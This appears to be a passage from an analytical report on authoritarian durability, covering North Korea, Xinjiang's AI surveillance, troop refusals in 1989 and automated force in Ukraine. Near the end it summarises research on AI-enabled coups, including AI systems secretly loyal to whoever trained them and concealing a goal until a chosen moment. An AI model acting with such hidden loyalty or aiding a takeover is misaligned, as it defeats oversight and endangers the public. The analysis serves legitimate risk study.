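The famine did weaken the regime's control in one way, because people who no longer received rations began to trade, travel without permits and bribe officials, many of whom were hungry too. Persuasion's *Why North Korea Survives*, by the political scientist Sheena Chestnut Greitens, describes how these informal markets gave citizens some economic independence and let in information from abroad. When the state tried to regain control in 2009 with a currency reform that wiped out many traders' savings, it faced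 what a Belfer Center policy brief calls "surprising popular protests".

Kim Jong-un later regulated and taxed much of the trade, and used the Covid-19 pandemic to seal the border. According to Greitens, China's pandemic controls and facial-recognition cameras made escape even harder. North Korea also earns money from arms sales to Russia and from hacking. This income goes to the leadership, which can use it to reward loyal officials even when the rest of the economy is doing badly.

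Byman and Lind judged correctly in 2010 that neither a coup nor a revolution was likely. They also thought the regime hadn't prepared adequately for Kim Jong-il's death. He died the following year, and his son, Kim Jong-un, took over and has stayed in power. Greitens reports that the son had begun to assemble a friendly elite several years earlier and later strengthened the party at the army's expense.

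Surveillance has become more technical since then. Baek (2025) writes in *Digital Architecture of Control* that the regime has digitised and expanded its methods, and that they will probably become more repressive. In 2025 the BBC examined a phone smuggled out of North Korea and found that it took a screenshot every few minutes and saved it where the user couldn't open it. But the regime didn't have such phones until years after its worst crisis, so digital surveillance can't explain how it survived that crisis.

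### How unusual is North Korea?

Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, compiled data on 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010. Regimes run by a dominant party have lasted about 25 years on average, personal dictatorships about ten, and military governments less. Nazi Germany's twelve years would be fairly typical of a personal dictatorship. About half of all regime changes in the data replaced one autocracy with another, so a regime's fall often didn't free the people living under it.

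If regimes last 25 years on average, each has about a 4% chance of ending in any given year. At that rate, a regime would also have about a 4% chance of lasting the 78 years since North Korea's founding in 1948. If sixty such regimes had started that year, we would expect two or three to still exist. Some of North Korea's apparent strength may therefore come from choosing it as an example because it survived.

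Its survival is still evidence of durability. Suppose 5% of party regimes each have a 0.5% chance of ending in any given year, and the rest have a 4% chance. After 78 years, about 46% of the surviving regimes would be the durable kind. Even a durable regime would have less than a 1% chance of lasting a thousand years.

Levitsky and Way (2022) compare the durability of autocracies in *Revolution and Dictatorship*. Most of those in their study that came out of violent social revolutions lasted at least thirty years, compared with about a fifth of the others. They argue that revolutionary regimes last longer because a long violent struggle destroys rival centres of power and leaves a united ruling group and an army loyal to it. But a movement able to win such a struggle was probably well organised beforehand, so the violence may not fully explain why these regimes lasted.

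North Korea fits this explanation only partly, because Soviet occupation first brought Kim Il-sung to power. But he built his elite from guerrillas who had fought the Japanese in Manchuria, and his army developed alongside the regime. Hitler had to rely on officers whose careers had begun under the Kaiser, some of whom tried to kill him.

### Which links held, and which exits stayed open

The two cases most strongly support the link between surveillance and violence. Informers identify people to punish, and the punishments discourage resistance and frighten others into informing. There is also good evidence that hardship can lead to dictatorship, but this happened mainly in fragile democracies and required help from politicians such as Hindenburg.

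Neither case shows all three harms continually reinforcing one another. In Germany, unemployment fell as repression grew. In North Korea, tighter control made people poorer, but hardship then loosened control, because hunger drove citizens to trade illegally and officials to take bribes. In the earlier two-harm model, this balancing feedback would make one link positive and the other negative, so a disturbance would swing back and forth and fade instead of growing. Control in North Korea did loosen in the 1990s and tighten again later, although outside income and deliberate policy explain much of the tightening.

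| Exit route | Nazi Germany | North Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Revolt | Almost closed after the arrests and party bans of 1933 | Almost closed; the protests of 2009 did not become a movement |
| Defection | Open, but the plot of 1944 failed | Partly open; Kim Jong-il reportedly faced an attempted coup and assassination attempts |
| Economic pressure | Weak; recovery came first, then plunder and forced labour | Weak; the elite kept its privileges during the famine |
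| Outside defeat | Open; it ended the regime | Open in 1950; nuclear weapons and powerful allies now largely close it |
| Death of a ruler | Never tested in peacetime | Open, but the regime has survived it twice |

North Korea's regime could still fall, though the opportunities are limited. Another succession could divide the elite, or its members could turn against a ruler who threatens them. China or Russia could also withdraw support, though neither has shown much desire for the regime to collapse. A world government would be vulnerable in a different way, because it would have no patron to rescue it from a famine.

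AI would probably make the most difference by reducing the number of people needed for surveillance. During North Korea's famine in the 1990s, control weakened partly because inspectors and border guards took bribes to get food. Software that read every message and tracked every phone would need electricity, equipment and a few trusted technicians, but not 200,000 neighbourhood leaders who live among the people they report on. A ruler who could afford such a system might get through a famine without even the partial loss of control that North Korea experienced.

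## Xinjiang and the surveillance of a whole population

Automated surveillance has so far saved less labour in Xinjiang, its best-known case, than one might expect. The region, in north-west China, has roughly 25 million people, about as many as North Korea, and its police use cameras, phone data and software on a scale that North Korea has never matched. But since 2014 the government has also sent 200,000 officials to visit people regularly and keep watch on them. North Korea needs about the same number to lead its neighbourhood units.

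The main targets are Xinjiang's 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) reports that since late 2016 the authorities have restricted their movement and religious practice and, by credible estimates, held up to a million of them in "political education" camps. A million would be about one in thirteen, counting children.

### From an electricity bill to a police interview

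Police use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) to choose many of the people they investigate. Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the platform's phone app in early 2018 and had Cure53, a Berlin security company, reverse engineer it. They read the source code and recreated many of the screens but could not log in, so their analysis is much better evidence of the tasks the app gave officers than of how the central system selected people to investigate.

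Some of the data comes from street cameras, checkpoints, electricity meters, devices that record the identity of nearby phones, and petrol stations where drivers must swipe an identity card. Officials collect the rest in people's homes or on the street, including blood type, height in centimetres and the colour of the family car. The system links each person's data to their identity number. Officers also record whether someone belongs to one of 36 "person types" or uses any of 51 internet tools they consider suspicious, among them WhatsApp and many virtual private networks, which hide a user's traffic.

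The rules that flag a person seem to be mostly of the form "if a, then b":

| What the system detects | What the officer has to find out |
|---|---|
| The person buying petrol is not the car's registered owner | Whether the driver borrowed the car, bought it recently or has no good reason |
| A home uses an unusual amount of electricity | Whether the cause is a new appliance, building work, farming or suspicious tools |
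| A phone, car or identity card drops out of the records | Why it disappeared and where its owner is |
| Someone stays abroad "too long" | Where they went, why, and whom they know there |
| Someone's relative gets a new phone number | Why the relative needed it |

Several human steps come between a flag and a detention:

1. The system sends an officer a "mission" that names the person and the problem.
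2. The officer questions the person or their relatives, and often searches their phones.
3. The officer picks an explanation from a menu, and reports whether the person seems suspicious and whether the police should investigate further.
4. Police interrogate those who remain under suspicion, without a lawyer present, and officials go through lists of names to decide whom to detain.

When the system recognises someone on a watch list at a checkpoint by their face, phone or identity card, it may prompt officers to collect more information, hold the person for questioning or arrest them at once.

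One man returned to Xinjiang with WhatsApp on his phone. He explained that phones in the country where he lived came with the app installed, and his wife sent a receipt when officers asked for one. The authorities soon took him to a camp. Another man set off an alarm at a shopping mall a week after his release from detention. The police told him that the list changed every day and agreed that he should stay at home.

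The AI in this system mostly recognises faces and number plates. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six government AI systems and finds the same contrast in Xinjiang between advanced data collection and crude rules for deciding whom to detain.

Even a far better system would make many mistakes when applied to so many people. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 of Xinjiang's Turkic Muslims were planning violence, and that the system caught 99% of them while wrongly flagging only 1% of everyone else. It would flag about 131,000 people, and officers would have to investigate them all, though only about 1,300 would be planning anything. One official said colleagues had worked so hard to keep up that their eyes were "tired and reddened".

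These errors don't necessarily defeat the system's purpose, because Human Rights Watch concluded that catching real terrorists was not a central goal. People who can't tell what is forbidden avoid much more than the rules forbid, and many former residents said they had stopped discussing anything important with family or neighbours.

The Chinese government says that Xinjiang has had no terrorist attacks since the campaign began. But detaining several hundred thousand people would probably have suppressed most opposition without any software, so we can't tell from Xinjiang how much the surveillance contributed.

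### Protests, thunderstorms and facial recognition

That requires comparing places with different amounts of surveillance technology. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) compared Chinese prefectures, which typically consist of a city and the surrounding countryside. They used a database of news reports to identify 9,267 local protests, demands and threats (such as boycott threats) between 2014 and 2020. They then searched almost three million government contracts and found about 28,000 between facial-recognition companies and police or other security agencies.

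When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, its purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had risen only slightly before the unrest, which suggests the police were reacting to it. But a third factor, such as a local economic shock, could have caused both.

The researchers used the weather to address this. When people elsewhere in China are protesting, a thunderstorm may determine whether a local protest goes ahead, but it has no obvious direct effect on what the police buy months later. Unrest explained by the weather raised police purchases by nearly 0.4 standard deviations. However, an algorithm chose which weather conditions to use, and its choice depended partly on chance. The median estimate over 100 runs was 0.24, which seems the safer figure.

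It is harder to test whether the technology works, because the police buy it where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison might make facial recognition look like a cause of protest. Beraja and colleagues instead measured how much unrest rose in weather that favours protest, and found that it rose less where the police already had more facial recognition. An increase of one standard deviation in the technology reduced the effect of such weather by about a quarter, and facial recognition combined with high-resolution cameras reduced it by about half. Cameras alone made no detectable difference.

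AI bought by hospitals, schools and banks didn't have this effect, so the result is probably not just a sign of well-run local government. But the estimate of a quarter is imprecise, with a margin of error from almost nothing to about half. Officials who buy more facial recognition might also be better at keeping protests out of the news. The researchers found similar results for protests, demands and threats, which offers some reassurance because these differ in political sensitivity and censors would presumably treat them differently.

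### How strong is the loop?

The companies also gained. In the two years after its first security contract in a prefecture with recent unrest, a firm produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of nearly half, and around five of the ten were for commercial customers. Access to government data is a likely reason. One police contract in Heilongjiang, in the north-east, required a system covering at least 30 million people, and few companies could collect that many faces on their own.

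Firms with these contracts also became about three times as likely to start exporting, though only around 1% of them exported at all. The researchers found no sign that firms without contracts lost out.

Beraja and colleagues conclude that autocracy and AI can reinforce each other. Unrest leads the police to buy AI, the purchases help companies improve it, and better AI strengthens the regime. They have good evidence for most of these links, but they did not test whether the software that firms wrote after winning a contract made later policing more effective. If it did not, the purchases subsidized the AI industry, but the resulting improvements did not strengthen the regime in return.

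Part of the process also limits itself, because if unrest leads to purchases and purchases reduce unrest, demand should fall as unrest does. Security contracts nevertheless increased steadily after 2013, so the police evidently had other reasons to buy. The researchers say they don't attribute China's political stability mainly to AI.

It is also hard to tell how much a reduction in local protests lowers the chance of revolution. Suppose a regime has a 1% chance of falling to a revolt each year. If that chance drops by a quarter, in proportion to local unrest, the probability that the regime survives revolt for fifty years rises from 61% to 69%. But if a successful revolt needs protests in ten cities at once, and each is independently a quarter less likely, the annual chance drops to about 0.06% and the fifty-year figure rises to 97%. Real protests aren't independent, because people copy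 one another, so the fifty-year figure is probably somewhere in the wide range between 69% and 97%.

### Buyers abroad

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, found 1,636 deals to export the technology between 2008 and 2021. Chinese firms made 250 of them and American firms 215. China was more likely to sell surveillance AI to autocracies and weak democracies than to mature democracies. The same was not true of its exports of other advanced technologies, or of American sales of surveillance AI.

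Autocracies and weak democracies bought more surveillance cameras from China in years of unrest. Purchases hadn't been rising beforehand, which suggests that unrest prompted them, much as it did inside China. Elections in these countries also tended to become less fair in the same years. The cameras may not have caused this, since a ruler who is already dismantling democracy may also buy cameras.

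China's part in the trade is easy to exaggerate. The average autocracy or weak democracy in the data made 8.5 deals, only about two of them with Chinese firms. Mature democracies, which are richer, averaged 18 deals. The data come largely from company announcements, and a deal to protect a bridge counts the same as one to watch a capital city.

Governments of different kinds use such systems, as the comparison by Sania and colleagues shows. They published it in June 2026 but examined most of their sources in July and August 2025:

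| System | Use | What the researchers report |
|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety, United States | Cameras that read number plates | In more than 6,000 cities; police often give vague reasons for their searches |
| Facial-recognition vans, United Kingdom | Spotting suspects in public | 13 police forces use them; officers have wide discretion |
| SlimmeCheck, Amsterdam | Detecting welfare fraud | The city dropped it after tests for bias |
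| Lavender, Gaza | Recommending people as targets for the Israeli military | About 10% of identifications wrong; reportedly no longer in use |
| IJOP, Xinjiang | Flagging people to the police | Still expanding |
| Sfera, Moscow | Paying metro fares by face | Police had used it to detain 141 people over protests by 2022 |

Moscow's police also arrested past protesters shortly before public holidays, when no protest had begun. The city had introduced Sfera as a convenience for passengers, which shows that a system introduced for one purpose can later be used for repression.

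The researchers had expected the features that enable repression, such as merged databases and weak oversight, to differ between democracies and autocracies, but they found them in both. However, they chose systems used for surveillance or policing, searched them for features that help repression, and left features that restrain it for later work, so they were likely to find some everywhere. Amsterdam may be the most informative case for judging whether such systems become permanent. Officials there published test results showing that SlimmeCheck did worse than the existing method, and then shut it down. Xinjiang's residents have no such way to end a bad system. But Amsterdam is only one of six cases, and the British and American systems are still growing.

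### Software that can read

Police use facial recognition to locate people, and they could use language models to monitor what people say, which until recently took human readers or crude lists of banned words. In March 2025 TechCrunch reported on a leaked Chinese dataset of 133,000 examples meant to help a language model find politically sensitive posts. The examples included complaints about rural poverty and about police officers who extorted money from businesses. A language model can often recognise the meaning of a complaint that a word list would miss because it contains none of the listed words.

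Police work could change in a similar way. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that it had banned a user apparently linked to the Chinese government who wanted help with a proposal to compare travel bookings with police records and warn of journeys by Uyghurs. Two months later, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute reported that China was developing models for Uyghur, Tibetan and other minority languages, partly to monitor public opinion. Few Han Chinese officials speak these languages well, so such models would remove an old obstacle to surveillance in Xinjiang.

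These reports show what officials and contractors wanted to build, but give much less evidence of how well it works. But the work involves reading messages, summarising interviews and checking one record against another, which language models now do cheaply. It is unclear how much of the surveillance consists of this kind of reading.

### The people behind the cameras

Chinese surveillance depends mainly on labour and organisation, according to Minxin Pei, a political scientist at Claremont McKenna College. In a 2024 interview with China Leadership Monitor about his book *The Sentinel State*, he argued that the technology has many blind spots. Someone who wears a mask and leaves their phone at home can avoid much of it. Around important political dates, local authorities may assign five people to watch a single target.

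China does this with a secret police force that is small for its population. Pei told The Diplomat (2024) that the country's main domestic security agency probably has about 100,000 agents. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, employed 91,000 full-time officers, and China would need 8.4 million to have as many per person. (China also has a Ministry of State Security, but Pei's *Piercing the Veil of Secrecy* (2024) describes its role in domestic political spying as largely secondary.) The Communist Party spreads the work among neighbourhood committees, universities and state companies, and recruits informants, mostly unpaid. Pei estimates from local yearbooks that China has between 9.8 and 15.4 million informants, around 1% of the population.

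This seems to conflict with *AI-tocracy*, which found that police departments hired fewer people in the year after buying facial recognition, and that more of the new hires worked at desks. Both can be true, because a camera may replace a patrol officer without replacing the neighbour who notices an unfamiliar visitor. It also follows that countries buying Chinese cameras don't get the control China has, since, as Pei puts it, they can't import the Communist Party.

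Extending Xinjiang's level of control would be expensive. If every region had as many visiting officials per resident as Xinjiang, China would need about 11 million and the world more than 60 million. That is possible, but the officials would require pay, supervision and a reason to stay loyal. Whether AI makes such control cheap depends on whether it can replace the visits.

Pei also thinks the system works well only while there are few people to watch. He estimates that the two main watch lists contain 7.3 to 12.7 million people, a little under 1% of the population. If a long slump drove another 1% to protest, he thinks they could overwhelm the system. A slump would also hurt the local governments that pay about 85% of the cost of domestic security. Mass unemployment caused by AI could do the same, unless the profits from automation reached the state.

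### November 2022

On 24 November 2022 a fire in an apartment building in Urumqi, Xinjiang's capital, killed ten people by the official count. Much of the city had been under Covid lockdown for more than three months. Many people believed the restrictions had trapped residents, which officials denied. Crowds marched in Urumqi the next day. Protests spread within days to Shanghai, Beijing and other cities, where many people held up blank sheets of paper to represent what they couldn't say. Some in Shanghai called for Xi Jinping to step down.

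WBUR (2024), a Boston radio station, reported that China had seen no widespread protests on the scale of Tiananmen in the 35 years since 1989, with the possible exception of the lockdown protests. Domestic security spending grew 24-fold between 1991 and 2020. Health apps recorded where people had been. In June 2022, officials in Zhengzhou misused the apps to stop a protest over frozen bank deposits by marking more than 1,300 depositors as infection risks. About a thousand depositors demonstrated there the following month anyway, and the authorities soon began to repay some of the money.

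Surveillance failed to prevent the November protests partly because there was little to detect in advance. The protests had no leaders to arrest and no organisation to infiltrate, and many participants had probably never been on a watch list. Millions of people had the same grievance, and the fire made them realise at the same time that others shared it.

The surveillance worked much better afterwards. Police used phone data to find people who had been near the protests, questioned them and detained some. The streets were quiet within about a week, and no lasting movement formed. Most of the marchers in Urumqi appear to have been Han Chinese. Uyghurs, who would have faced much harsher punishment, largely stayed away.

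On 7 December the government abandoned most of its lockdown policy. The protests probably hastened this, but the virus was also already spreading faster than testing and quarantine could contain, the economy was suffering, and the government had begun to relax some rules on 11 November. The government met many of the protesters' demands on Covid but none of their demands for political freedom.

### What rulers stop hearing

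The lockdowns lasted until people in many cities were angry enough to risk arrest, so the leadership had probably misjudged their anger. Surveillance can make such mistakes more likely. Beraja and colleagues cite an argument that news of local unrest helps China's central government learn what local officials would rather hide, which may be partly why censors often allow such reports. A mayor who uses facial recognition to prevent a protest against his corruption also keeps Beijing from hearing about the corruption.

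Rulers could try to learn by reading private messages instead, and language models would let them read far more. But people who know that the state reads their messages stop writing what they think, as Xinjiang's former residents described. With more surveillance, rulers would then collect more data but learn less about what people think. This is balancing feedback, since badly informed rulers make unpopular decisions that provoke unrest. The feedback is limited, however, because a ruler who mainly wants to know who is meeting whom can learn this from phone locations, without needing anyone's honest opinion.

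### Prevention or a higher price

In most of China, surveillance has made revolt harder without preventing it. It works best against small groups, known opponents, and people who must organise for months before they act. It is much weaker against sudden anger shared by millions, but it can stop a protest from growing into a movement, which may matter more for a regime's survival. Pei told the podcast Democracy Paradox that surveillance would remain "a major obstacle" to democratic forces but not "the decisive factor".

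Surveillance has come close to preventing opposition among Uyghurs in Xinjiang, but the state combined it with mass detention and could draw on the money and officials of a country more than fifty times as populous as the region. A world government would have no larger society to draw on, so it would need machines to do much of what the 200,000 visiting officials do in Xinjiang. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) classes AI surveillance of hundreds of millions of people as a catastrophe from which societies could generally recover, and reserves "existential" for a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove. The evidence from China suggests that surveillance alone doesn't make a regime permanent, because the regime could still end in other ways.

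Defection may be the most important of these, so a ruler may gain more from watching the police than from watching everyone else. Pei considers regime insiders the only plausible threat to Xi's rule today. Xinjiang's police app scores officials on how well they carry out their tasks and lets their superiors monitor them. As part of the campaign, the authorities have also detained officials they suspected of disloyalty.

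## Soldiers who refused orders in 1989, and what automated force changes

Soldiers and police can end a regime by refusing to defend it. In 1989 the communist governments of China, East Germany and Romania sent armed men against large and mostly unarmed crowds, and in each country some of those men or their commanders held back. The East German and Romanian regimes had collapsed by the end of the year, but the Chinese Communist Party still governs.

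### Beijing replaces a general

On 18 May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian, commander of the elite 38th Group Army, left a Beijing hospital to receive orders. His army was stationed about 90 miles south of the capital. Students had been occupying Tiananmen Square for weeks, and the leadership wanted his troops in the city within two days to enforce martial law. He was to send 15,000 men with weapons, ammunition and 200 to 300 armoured vehicles, according to Human Rights in China's *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (2025), a transcript of his court martial.

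Xu told his superiors that the protests needed a political solution and that he was unwilling to take part. He explained to the court that the sides are clear in combat, but that in Beijing "good people and bad people are mixed together". He still passed the order on to his army by telephone, and he told the judges that the unit should carry it out even if he would not.

Removing Xu from command took one night. Using a leaked six-hour video of his trial, Torigian (2026) reports in *Obedience, Ambiguity, and Punishment* that fellow officers persuaded Xu the next day to lead the army after all, and that he started to prepare it. But Yang Shangkun, a vice-chairman of the commission that runs the armed forces, had already decided to remove him. The 38th marched without Xu, and he later went to prison.

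Beijing's residents held up the army for longer than Xu did. Crowds stopped the troops on 20 May. *Tales of Army Discord Show Tiananmen Square in a New Light* (Jacobs and Buckley, 2014) describes a convoy of 10,000 soldiers that sat on a main avenue for three days while students brought them food and argued with them. Commanders worried that the men might waver, so they moved them to the edge of the city for ten days of indoctrination. The leadership mobilised between 180,000 and 250,000 troops from across the country. On 3 June it ordered them to retake the square "at any cost", and the troops killed between several hundred and more than a thousand civilians.

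Even that night, at least one commander held back. Xu Feng, who led a division of another army, kept his men in the eastern suburbs and pretended his radio was broken. This did not change the outcome, because other units were already shooting their way to the square.

### Leipzig and Romania

On 8 October, East Germany's leader, Erich Honecker, ordered his regional party chiefs to prevent any further "riots". In *Mit polizeilichen Mitteln ist dieser Erscheinung nicht mehr zu begegnen* (roughly, "Police methods can no longer deal with this", a quote from a police report), Hertle describes the preparations in Leipzig for the following evening. About 8,000 police, secret police, factory militiamen and soldiers were to prevent a march. If one formed anyway, they were to split it up, surround the smaller groups and arrest the leaders. The authorities openly threatened to use weapons.

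Commanders had expected up to 50,000 people, and more than 70,000 came. In five of the militia companies, only 40% to 58% of the men turned up. At 6.35 pm the city's police chief got the interior minister to agree that the police would only protect themselves. Leipzig's acting party chief telephoned Egon Krenz, a senior member of the leadership in Berlin, to ask whether to break up the march at the railway station as planned. By the time Krenz rang back, the marchers had passed the station. Honecker could not be reached, according to Museum in der Runden Ecke's *October 9, 1989*. He lost office nine days later, and the Berlin Wall opened within a month.

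This was more a decision by officials than a mutiny. They could see on a live television feed that they had too few men. The missing militiamen contributed to the decision, as did the size and calm of the crowd. The demonstrators attacked nobody, so the police never had cause to defend themselves. The Soviet troops stationed in East Germany, who had crushed an uprising there in 1953, stayed in their barracks.

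Romania's army obeyed at first. On 17 December Nicolae Ceaușescu ordered the army and the Securitate, his secret police, to fire on demonstrators in Timișoara if necessary, and they killed a number of people. He left for a state visit to Iran the next day. EBSCO's *Ceauşescu Is Overthrown in Romania* reports that a general strike followed and more than 100,000 people filled the city centre on 20 December. When ordered to shoot again, the army and some Securitate units went back to barracks instead.

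Ceaușescu came home and called a rally in Bucharest, which turned against him. The political scientist Milan Svolik writes in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* that Ceaușescu offered higher salaries, then ordered the security forces to disperse the crowd, but that the army stopped using force once protests had spread across the country. Ceaușescu fled on 22 December, and soldiers shot him three days later. The chief of the general staff went on television to order every unit back to barracks and forbid firing on civilians. Google Arts & Culture's *The National Television Tower during the Romanian Revolution* reproduces his statement.

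Historians still dispute who turned against the regime and when. The Archive of the Romanian Revolution of December 1989 (2014) discusses one writer's view that the head of the Securitate was distancing himself from the regime on the night of 21 December, while the defence minister was still helping to run the repression. The Center for History and New Media's *The Unique Experience of Romania* explains that historians also disagree about who did much of the shooting after Ceaușescu fled.

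| | Beijing | Leipzig | Romania |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | Enforce martial law; later, retake the square at any cost | Prevent the march or break it up | Fire on demonstrators if necessary |
| Who held back | One army commander, openly; one division commander, secretly | Many militiamen, then the police chief and the minister | The army in Timișoara, then the army as a whole |
| Time to find replacements | Two weeks | Minutes | About two days |
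| Other forces available | Troops from all over China | None that evening | Parts of the Securitate |

Xu refused alone, and early enough for the leadership to work around him. Torigian adds that even opponents of martial law accepted Deng Xiaoping, China's most powerful leader, as an authority within the party. On 9 October, nobody in Berlin took charge as Deng had, and by 22 December Ceaușescu had no other army to send.

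How much a ruler gains from needing fewer soldiers depends on whether they refuse independently or together. If he has ten army units, each with an independent 50% chance of refusing, and needs five of them, he fails 38% of the time. If he needs only two, he fails about 1% of the time. But if there is also a 10% chance that all ten refuse together, as Romania's units more or less did, his risk of failure stays above 10% as long as he needs any of them. Machines that reduce the number of soldiers he needs would therefore protect him much better against individual refusals like Xu Qinxian's than against a collective one like Timișoara's.

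### How often refusal decides the outcome

Svolik counted 316 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. This count excludes natural deaths, elections and orderly successions. He could establish how 303 of them lost power.

| How the leader lost power | Leaders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Removal by regime insiders | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
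| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Insiders here include ministers and party bosses as well as officers. Their large share of the cases overstates the importance of defection as an exit route, because most of these cases removed a ruler and kept the regime. The Soviet Union, for example, remained a dictatorship after Brezhnev's faction removed Khrushchev in 1964. The table also understates the role of soldiers in the second row. Svolik's example of a popular uprising is the one against Ceaușescu, which needed the army to stop shooting.

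Some rulers gather so much power that their allies can no longer credibly threaten them. Svolik calls them established autocrats, and his examples include Stalin, Castro and Saddam Hussein. He thinks such rulers are rare, because allies usually resist before it is too late.

*Why Civil Resistance Works*, a 2008 article by Stephan and Chenoweth, compared 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that sought to change a regime, expel an occupier or secede. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and the violent ones 26%. Security forces defected on a large scale in 52% of the successful nonviolent campaigns and 32% of the successful violent ones.

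Stephan and Chenoweth also report that such defections made nonviolent campaigns 46 times more likely to succeed, which can't be true of the probability, since more than half of nonviolent campaigns succeed. The number is a ratio of odds. If a campaign without defections had a 30% chance of success, multiplying its odds by 46 would raise that chance to about 95%, which is still a very large effect. But soldiers often change sides because a campaign already looks likely to win, and Stephan and Chenoweth acknowledge that their data don't account for the order of events and so can't establish cause. The data also leave out campaigns that the police crushed at the start, which makes the nonviolent success rate look higher than it was.

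Chenoweth and Stephan expected nonviolence to make security forces more likely to defect, but their test found no significant effect. A campaign's size may matter more. In a summary of their later book, *Why Civil Resistance Works*, Levine reports that 60% of the larger nonviolent campaigns won defections from the security forces.

Nearly half of the successful nonviolent campaigns succeeded without mass defections. Yet an essay that Saylor Academy uses for teaching, based on forty confrontations between dictators and crowds, calls the military the ultimate arbiter of whether a regime survives. Leipzig suggests how both could be true. The police there never disobeyed the order because their commanders withdrew it, partly out of doubt about what the men could or would do. A ruler with perfectly obedient machines would have no such doubts, so even some campaigns that could otherwise succeed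 without defections would be at risk.

### Replacing supporters with AI

Even dictators now depend on soldiers, officials and workers, each of whom can refuse to cooperate. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this dependence, and they describe three ways it could do so.

The most direct danger is an AI workforce loyal to one person. During a tense rivalry with another power, a head of state might insist that robot soldiers follow both the law and his orders, without anyone settling which comes first when the two conflict. After seizing power, he could replace even the allies who helped him. A second danger is a system that appears to serve an institution but is secretly loyal to whoever arranged its training. Researchers have already built models that conceal a goal until a chosen moment, and testers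 could miss such behaviour, especially if the developer is technically far ahead of them. Finally, a few executives or officials might keep the best systems to themselves and use them to plan a takeover, design weapons or break into military networks. They might not need to control a whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out.

The three researchers say this requires AI much more capable than the systems of April 2025, including robots that can fully replace soldiers. They concede that AI will not be slavishly loyal to leaders by default, and that there will probably be pressure to make it follow the law. They recommend building AI to follow the law, buying military AI from several suppliers, and letting no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup.

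A machine that reliably refused illegal orders might be a better safeguard than a frightened conscript, since every copy would refuse at once, but it would have been little help in 1989. In all three countries the orders came from the recognised authorities, and the demonstrations in Beijing and Leipzig were illegal. Xu objected that the order was wrong and would lead to bloodshed. To refuse as he did, a machine would have to disobey some lawful orders, and few governments would buy such a machine. Beijing quickly removed Xu, and a ruler who controlled the software could remove a machine's ability to disobey just as quickly.

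### What the machines in Ukraine can do

The war in Ukraine shows how far automated force has developed by late 2026. Both sides use drones with AI, and President Zelenskyy has warned that AI could be leading battlefield decisions as soon as 2027 (Kakissis, 2026, *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*). *‘We don’t have infantry’* (Livingstone, 2026) describes a front line increasingly held by machines because Ukraine has too few soldiers.

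Autonomy has gone furthest in the last part of a drone's flight, because jamming cuts the radio link between pilot and drone, and a drone that can finish the job alone is much more useful than one that can't. UNN's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on flying without GPS or constant communication, says AI can navigate, recognise targets and correct a drone's course under jamming, but cannot yet replace the operator completely. One user told Martyshchenko, in *Знайшов – уразив* ("Found it, hit it"), that the software can pick out a target from a kilometre away when the pilot can't see it.

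| Step | Who or what does it in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Choosing the mission and the area | People |
| Launching, arming and recharging | Mostly people |
| Navigating under jamming | Increasingly software |
| Finding and recognising a target | Software and pilots together |
| Deciding to attack | Usually people; in some systems, software |
| The final approach | Often software |
| Repairs, spare parts and manufacture | People, with machine tools and imported components |

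A drone that follows a target its pilot has picked is not fully autonomous, since a person made the choice. That distinction is becoming less clear, however. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, fears that battlefield incentives will eliminate human targeting. Some weapons may have operated without it earlier. In 2021 a UN panel reported that fighters in Libya had used drones programmed to attack without any link to an operator, though it didn't establish whether they had killed anyone that way. Israel's Lavender system in Gaza, by contrast, left the attack to officers and pilots.

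Without the people in the table, the force would stop working within days. Batteries run flat, propellers break, and software that recognises the enemy's vehicles needs new data when the enemy changes how they look.

### Holding a city

Killing soldiers at a front is also an easier task for a machine than controlling a population. Most people between two front lines are combatants, and an army at war will tolerate many errors there. In a city almost everyone is a civilian, and the government needs most of them alive and at work. Its forces have to search flats, arrest particular people, guard prisons and keep roads open, month after month, and a flying bomb can do none of this. Xu saw the same difficulty when he contrasted combat with martial law.

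That is a high standard for automated policing, but a ruler who only wants to prevent another Leipzig might accept a lower one. He could announce that drones will attack any gathering of more than fifty people in the city centre. The drones would not have to tell good people from bad, and students could not persuade them to hold back during a three-day standoff. Existing technology is probably close to being able to do this in one square on one evening. The method would be much cruder than what Xinjiang's police have, and it would not prevent strikes, slow work or people staying at home.

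Massacres also create problems for a regime that obedient machines don't remove. The killings in Timișoara on 17 December led to a general strike and bigger crowds three days later. Part of the backlash's effect came from soldiers refusing to shoot a second time. Machines would eliminate that part, but the workers would still be on strike.

### Technicians, captured machines and rebels

Automated forces would need fewer people, so a regime could more easily staff them with people willing to obey. Technicians could still refuse, even discreetly, by reporting that a machine was broken, as Xu Feng did with his radio. But suppose that 10% of the 8,000 men assembled in Leipzig would have obeyed any order. Those 800 men could not have stopped 70,000 people. If machines let one person do the work of twenty, the regime would need only 400 people, and it could choose them all from the 800 if it knew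 who they were. It could then pay them well and watch them closely.

Each of those 400 would also have far more power than a militiaman had. One engineer with access to the control software might ground the whole fleet, or turn it on the ruler. Automation would move the danger from the ranks to a small circle of insiders, and Svolik's data suggest that insiders were already the greater danger.

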